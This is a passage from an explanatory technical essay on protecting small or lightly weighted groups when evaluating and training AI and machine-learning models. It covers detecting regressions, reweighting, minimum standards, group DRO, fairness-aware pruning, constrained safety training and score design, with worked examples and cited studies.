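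Testing the old version on questions that the new version failed can make the new version look worse even when the two are equally good. Suppose that each version has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. The old version will get about 80% of the collected questions right, which looks like a serious loss, but the new version would also get about 80% right if asked again. The developer should use the failures only to describe the suspected region, then collect new items from it and run both versions on them with the paired test.

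A person can find new members of the region by labelling items by hand, but this is slow when they are rare. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced the work by having a program choose which items a person should check, mostly those it was least sure about. On several slices of a dataset of toxic comments, the program identified members about as well with 2% to 10% of the labels as with far more.

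### Predicting the group and reweighting the score

Sometimes developers know which groups matter and have labels for them in the training data but not in the test data. In *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) address this by training a second model to estimate the probability that each test item belongs to each group. They give small groups larger weights and count each item by its expected weight, calculated from those probabilities.

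In one illustration, a disease has a common form A, which accounts for 90% of patients, and a rare form B. A model detects 95% of A cases but only 10% of B cases. Its overall detection rate is therefore 86.5%, which hides how badly it does on B. Weighting the two forms equally lowers the rate to 52.5%.

To give the two groups equal influence, each B patient must count nine times as much as each A patient. If the second model estimates a 70% chance that a patient has form B, that patient's weight is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. Using probabilities gives doubtful cases an intermediate weight, whereas a firm guess would set the weight to either 9 or 1.

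Maxson and colleagues tested reweighting by predicted groups on a large collection of datasets. Without reweighting, the overall score correlated at 0.985 with performance on the largest group and 0.789 with performance on the smallest, a gap of 0.196. Reweighting by predicted groups reduced the gap to 0.129, and using true labels reduced it to 0.047, so the predictions achieved a little under half of the correction that true labels did. Reweighting can also raise the score, because small groups are sometimes easier than large ones.

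The prediction is least reliable for unusual members of a small group, and the main model may get those same cases wrong. Suppose ten of 100 patients have form B and the second model recognises only five of them, including the one whose disease the main model detected. If the second model treats the other five as A patients, the reweighted score is 67.5% instead of 52.5%. The method also cannot help with a group like the patients without chest drains until somebody has labelled some of them.

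### Complaints, staged releases and logs

Some losses are discovered only once people are using the system. Complaints can reveal a problem that no test covered, as they did with Claude Code in 2026. But a loss that affects few requests is hard to detect from the total number of complaints. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, 20% of the answers are wrong, and one wrong answer in 200 leads to a complaint. It gets about 1,000 complaints a day, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 32. If accuracy falls by 10 points in a region with 1% of the requests, the service gets five more complaints a day, too few to notice in the total.

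The change is much easier to see when complaints are sorted by subject, because those from that region rise from 10 to 15 a day. But people complain only about problems they can recognise. A clumsy poem is obvious at once, but someone wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may not find out for months, or may never connect the harm with the answer.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. Random selection keeps the mix of cases roughly the same in both groups, and few people are affected if something goes wrong. But how quickly the developer can detect a problem depends on which cases they check. In the example above, a release to 1% of users covers 10,000 requests a day, about 100 of them from the affected region. A developer who knew which region to check would need about 110 of its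 requests, roughly a day's worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point fall. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would need about a million requests, or 100 days, to detect a fall of 0.1 points. In both cases, somebody would also have to judge whether the answers were right.

Logs can also reveal a problem before anyone knows which cases it affects. The analysts who found altered ambulance records started from an unnatural step in the response times at eight minutes. Similarly, a cluster of answers just below a word limit would suggest that the limit was shortening them, but it wouldn't show whether the missing words mattered.

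Logs of AI agents contain more detail. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide which tests to run first after a change to an agent that repairs software. The researchers group the test tasks into slices, then train a model to predict failure from signals in the logs, such as how much the agent switches between exploring, editing and testing code. They run a few tasks from each slice on the new version and rank the slices by how much the predicted risk of failure has risen. On every dataset and testing budget they tried, testing slices in this order found the worsened ones sooner than testing in random order.

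Random order is a weak baseline, and these logs came from tests where the correct repair was already known. One of the signals compares the files the agent edited with the files in that repair, so a live service could not compute it. Behaviour can also stay the same while the answers get worse. For example, a model that misses a collapsed lung may take as long and write as fluent a report as one that finds it.

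## Designing a score that protects lightly weighted cases

Once developers know which region is losing, they can give it a larger weight, set a minimum standard for it, optimise whichever region does worst, or limit how much any region may lose compared with the old version. Each remedy changes the effective weights. Under the first, developers choose the new weight, but under the others it depends on how well each region is doing.

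### A minimum standard as a weight

In the earlier two-region model, where a tenth of cases are hard and every case gets the same time *t*, the best setting at λ = 0.03 is t = 3.79. It gives 61.2% quality in the hard region and a score of 0.827. Suppose the developers now require at least 70% there:

1 − e^(−t/4) = 0.70, so t = 4 × ln(1/0.30) = 4.82

Any further time would lower the score, so the system stops at 4.82. The score is then

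S = 0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.70 − 0.03 × 4.82 = 0.818

The requirement costs about 0.009, or 0.9 points. The developers could have reached the same setting by giving the hard region a larger weight *w*. The best setting satisfies

0.9e^(−t) + (w/4)e^(−t/4) = 0.03

At t = 4.82, e^(−t) is 0.0081 and e^(−t/4) is 0.30. The equation becomes 0.0073 + 0.075w = 0.03, so w = 0.303. The 70% minimum therefore has the same effect as raising the region's weight from 0.10 to about 0.30.

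Mathematicians call the extra 0.203 a Lagrange multiplier or shadow price. It is also the rate at which the score falls as the minimum rises, so raising the minimum from 70% to 71% lowers the score by about 0.2 points. The equivalent weight rises to 0.57 for a minimum of 80% and 1.20 for a minimum of 90%. A minimum of 60% adds no weight, because the region already exceeds it.

A weight and a minimum stop being equivalent when conditions change. If the time penalty rises to 0.05, quality in the hard region falls to 61% under a fixed weight of 0.30 but stays at 70% under the minimum. Matching the minimum would then require a weight of 0.57.

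The table compares the remedies at λ = 0.03. The limit on losses lets each region's quality fall at most 5 points below its level at λ = 0.01. The last column uses the original weights.

| Remedy | Weights (easy, hard) | Time | Easy region | Hard region | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.10 | 3.79 | 97.7% | 61.2% | 82.7 |
| Double the hard region's weight | 0.9, 0.20 | 4.26 | 98.6% | 65.5% | 82.5 |
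| Minimum of 70% | 0.9, 0.30 | 4.82 | 99.2% | 70.0% | 81.8 |
| No region falls more than 5 points | 0.9, 0.30 | 4.78 | 99.2% | 69.7% | 81.9 |
| Optimise the worst region | 0, 1 | 8.48 | 99.98% | 88.0% | 73.3 |

Optimising the worst region puts all the weight on the hard cases, because they do worse at every setting. People with easy cases then wait more than twice as long for almost no benefit. Where possible, separate time settings are better than any of these remedies. They give the same 88% in the hard region and an original score of 84.1.

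### When no weight gives the right answer

A minimum isn't always equivalent to a weight. Suppose a team has three versions of a system:

| Version | Easy region | Hard region |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% |
| B | 86% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 90% |

If the team wants the version that does best on easy cases among those that reach 70% on hard ones, it should choose B. But no weighted average ranks B first. With weights that add up to 1, A ranks first when the hard region's weight is below 0.31, and C when it is above.

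Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that training neural networks can raise the same problem, and that developers can't easily tell in advance whether it will. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. In their example, developers want to set at least half of a network's parameters to zero, and need seven full training runs to find a penalty that does this without zeroing too many.

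They recommend stating the required level and letting the weight adjust during training. The weight rises while the system falls short of that level and drops when it exceeds it. In the two-region model, adding the shortfall to the weight after each round raises the weight from 0.10 to 0.19, then to 0.24, and gradually towards 0.30.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated minimum makes developers more accountable than a weight does. Anyone can check whether a system meets a minimum of 70%, but a weight of 0.30 doesn't guarantee any particular result, and a developer who lowers it can pass the change off as routine tuning. They accept that fixed weights suit preferences that are open to compromise.

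### Optimising the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to do as well as possible on the group where its error is highest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how to make it work for large neural networks. The paper's algorithm keeps a weight for each group, repeatedly increases the weights of groups with high error, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

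They tested it on three tasks. The first was to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs described earlier. The second was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background could mislead, since only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The third was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group.

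| Task | Ordinary training | Larger weights for smaller groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Weighting each group by the inverse of its size worked well for the photographs but hurt the worst group in the sentence task. Some groups are easier to learn than others of the same size, so size alone is a poor guide to how much weight a group needs. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that suitable weights always exist if the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, but may not exist otherwise. For neural networks, the error generally isn't convex.

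With standard training settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on the hair task, which was 41.1% with or without it. The networks had memorised nearly all the training photographs, so the training error was close to zero in every group and changing the groups' weights made little difference. The method helped only when the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, by penalising large parameters more heavily or stopping training early.

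Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to mathematical reasoning in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They group questions by how often the model has recently solved them, and move questions between groups as it improves. Each group's weight is proportional to e^(η × average loss), so a higher η shifts more weight to the group with the highest loss. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.5, they get 40% and 60% of the weight at η = 1, but 2% and 98% at η = 10. Developers can therefore use η to choose a balance between weighting all groups equally and weighting only the worst one.

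In a small study on the MATH benchmark, this raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%. In the main experiments, which used three sizes of Qwen model, accuracy rose on all six tests, including the easier ones. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 72.1% to 75.8% on MATH 500 and from 30.5% to 41.0% on a set of olympiad problems. The researchers reported each run at its best point, so the smallest gains may not be reliable.

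### Limiting the damage from compression

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, set a limit for each group when pruning a network:

(fall in the group's accuracy) − (fall in overall accuracy) ≤ ε

If ε is 3 points and overall accuracy falls by 1, no group may lose more than 4. This rule accounts for how well the original network did on each group, unlike the earlier method, which tries to give every group the same error. The rule doesn't limit the fall in overall accuracy, so if that fell by 10 points, a group could lose 13.

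Hashemizadeh and colleagues tested their limit on photographs of faces, grouped by race and gender, after removing 92.5% of a network's parameters. On the training photographs, the worst-affected group lost 30.7 points more accuracy than the average with ordinary retraining. The limit cut this excess loss to 2.3 points. On new photographs, the limit did not lower accuracy, but the excess loss was 3.3 points with it and 3.6 with ordinary retraining, a difference well within the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, reliably prevents uneven losses on new data.

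Recent work on other models is more encouraging. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term to the pruning objective that compares the model's internal results on paired inputs. This method reduced bias on two question-answering tests across nine language models, with no loss in general performance. Zhang (2026), in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, reduced the rise in perplexity for the worst group by 12.6% to 20.9% in three language models by pruning their early layers less. Zhang also warns against trusting a convenient proxy for the damage. One such proxy gave consistent results and predicted a 16.1% improvement, but the models selected with it were 6.0% to 7.7% worse than two alternatives.

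Retraining a pruned model on everyone's data doesn't necessarily even out the losses across groups. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), light retraining reduced a speech recogniser's errors for every group, but it helped the groups with low error rates more, so the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rate grew.

Developers can also apply limits when choosing between finished models. For a brain–computer interface, *ORBITAL* (2026) picks the smallest model whose accuracy and resistance to deliberately altered inputs stay within set margins of the full model's. Those margins apply to overall results, so to protect a small region, a similar rule would need separate margins for each region.

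### Minimum standards in chatbot training

Developers can train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. The threshold enters the reward as an additional weight:

reward = helpfulness + μ × (safety − threshold)

Training raises μ when average safety is below the threshold and lowers it when average safety is above. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the weights add up to a fixed total, so giving a requirement more weight leaves less for the main reward. Under the same rule, a 70% minimum in the two-region model would require weights of 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 0.30 and 0.9.

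These adjustments can overshoot. The weight grows while the model is unsafe, the model then becomes more cautious than necessary, the weight falls, and the cycle repeats. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces these swings by predicting the next shortfall as twice the latest one minus the previous one. If the shortfall has shrunk from 6 points to 4, for example, training uses a value of 2.

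The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter chatbot on about 27,000 prompts, with settings chosen to make the usual method unstable. Their method met the safety requirement and scored higher than the usual one on both helpfulness and safety. But the same automatic models supplied the training rewards and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the answers safer. The requirement also applies only to average safety across all prompts, so a chatbot could meet it while becoming less safe in one language or on one subject.

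### Choosing the mix of training data

Developers can also change the weights by changing how many training examples come from each group. They often aim for equal numbers, but *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many unequal mixes can work about as well. The paper uses a simplified mathematical model with four groups to calculate the average of the groups' accuracies for 117,649 mixes. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%.

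They then used the model to find which change in the mix would raise this average fastest. On artificial bird pictures, repeating examples until every group had an equal share left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, close to the original 37.6%. Repeating them to match the recommended mix raised it to 54.1%.

The researchers chose this starting mix because their method and equal shares would change it in very different ways, so the gain would often be smaller with other mixes. Their figures for removing examples to equalise the groups also contain an error, because the average across groups (77.7%) can't be lower than the worst-group accuracy (83.7%). Still, a developer who can't collect enough examples to give every group an equal share may not need to.

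### How many numbers a score needs

People who know how a score works may try to raise it in ways that make something else worse. In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) study how to prevent this in American hospital ratings, which summarise hundreds of measures. They let a score have several components and count a hospital as improving only if no component falls. They then ask how few components can guarantee that an improving hospital hasn't got worse on any underlying measure.

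If death rates from pneumonia and COVID-19 always rise and fall together, the score needs only one of them. But if reducing pneumonia deaths always means using more unnecessary antibiotics, the score needs to measure both, because a single number would let a hospital appear to improve on one by getting worse on the other.

In general, the change in each measure must be a weighted sum of the changes in the components, with no negative weights. If quality can change independently in each of 20 regions, the score needs 20 components, which amounts to reporting every region separately.

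Links between measures can reduce the number of components a score needs. Suppose there are four measures, and the first and third always add up to the same total as the second and fourth. Three components are then enough, but only if some measures can count negatively, which means one of a hospital's component scores could fall even though it improved on every measure. The designer needs four components to rule this out.

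A single weighted average gives a much weaker guarantee. If every weight is positive, a hospital with the highest possible score can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Version A in the earlier example meets this condition, although it gets half the hard cases wrong.

The theory works only if the links between measures still hold when hospitals respond to the score. Pneumonia and COVID-19 death rates may move together in past data because the same patients are vulnerable to both, but a hospital paid to reduce one might find a treatment that does nothing for the other. Designers should drop a measure only if they have reason to think hospitals can't change it separately from the measures that remain.

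### Choosing groups and measuring small ones

All of these remedies except Panaganti and colleagues' difficulty groups require someone to choose the groups, and a group nobody has thought of gets no protection. Forming groups automatically by difficulty requires no labels, but a difficulty group can mix many languages or kinds of patient and hide a loss in one of them. Sagawa and colleagues' additional experiments suggest that group DRO can still help when the chosen groups are only roughly right. The search methods in the previous section can also suggest groups to add.

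Minimum scores are unreliable for groups with few test items. Suppose each region must score at least 70%. A region whose true accuracy is 75% will fall below that on a 100-item test about one time in ten. With 20 such regions, at least one will appear to fail almost nine times in ten. A region whose true accuracy is only 65% will pass about one time in six. Using more test items per region reduces both kinds of error.

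During training, a single batch may contain only a few examples from a small group. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore calculate each group's accuracy from its most recent examples across many batches.

Models also tend to memorise small groups' training examples. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' bird experiments, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's training error, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. A group of 100 gets ten times the correction of a group of 10,000. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, small groups did better but large ones did worse.

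### The cost to everyone else

Protecting one group can also increase total errors. On the hair task, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2 points, which is about 20 more errors in every 1,000 photographs. If the test photographs have the same mix as the training set, only eight or nine of those 1,000 show blond men, the smallest group. Whether protecting them is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does in each group, which accuracy doesn't measure.

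*DRPruning* (2024) describes worst-group methods as potentially too conservative. The problem is greatest when the worst group can't improve much. If a region in the time model has τ = 40, a system with one time setting must spend 48 units of time on every case to reach 70% in that region. At λ = 0.03, the time penalty would be 1.44, which is more than the maximum average quality of 1. Cases in such a region, like the hopeless cases described earlier, may be better passed to an expert.

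A minimum standard usually lowers the original score less than optimising the worst group does, because it stops adding weight to a region once the region meets it. In the two-region model, the 70% minimum lowers the original score by 0.9 points, and optimising the worst region lowers it by 9.4. The difference depends on where the developers set the minimum, and they can't work out from the arithmetic how good is good enough.

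### When the minimum becomes the target

A minimum gives developers no extra reason to improve a region that already meets it. If a region is at 90% and the minimum is 70%, an optimiser can let it fall 20 points whenever the time saved adds more to the composite score than the fall subtracts at the region's ordinary weight. England's ambulance trusts had a similar incentive under the eight-minute target.

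A limit on losses relative to the old version would prevent a sudden drop from 90% to 70%. But if each release may fall 5 points from the one before, the region can still reach 70% after four releases. Developers can prevent this by comparing every release with the same reference version and keeping a fixed minimum.

If developers try many versions against the same test, some will pass by luck or by fitting its particular questions. The final check therefore needs new questions, just as code optimised for speed needs to be tested on held-out inputs.
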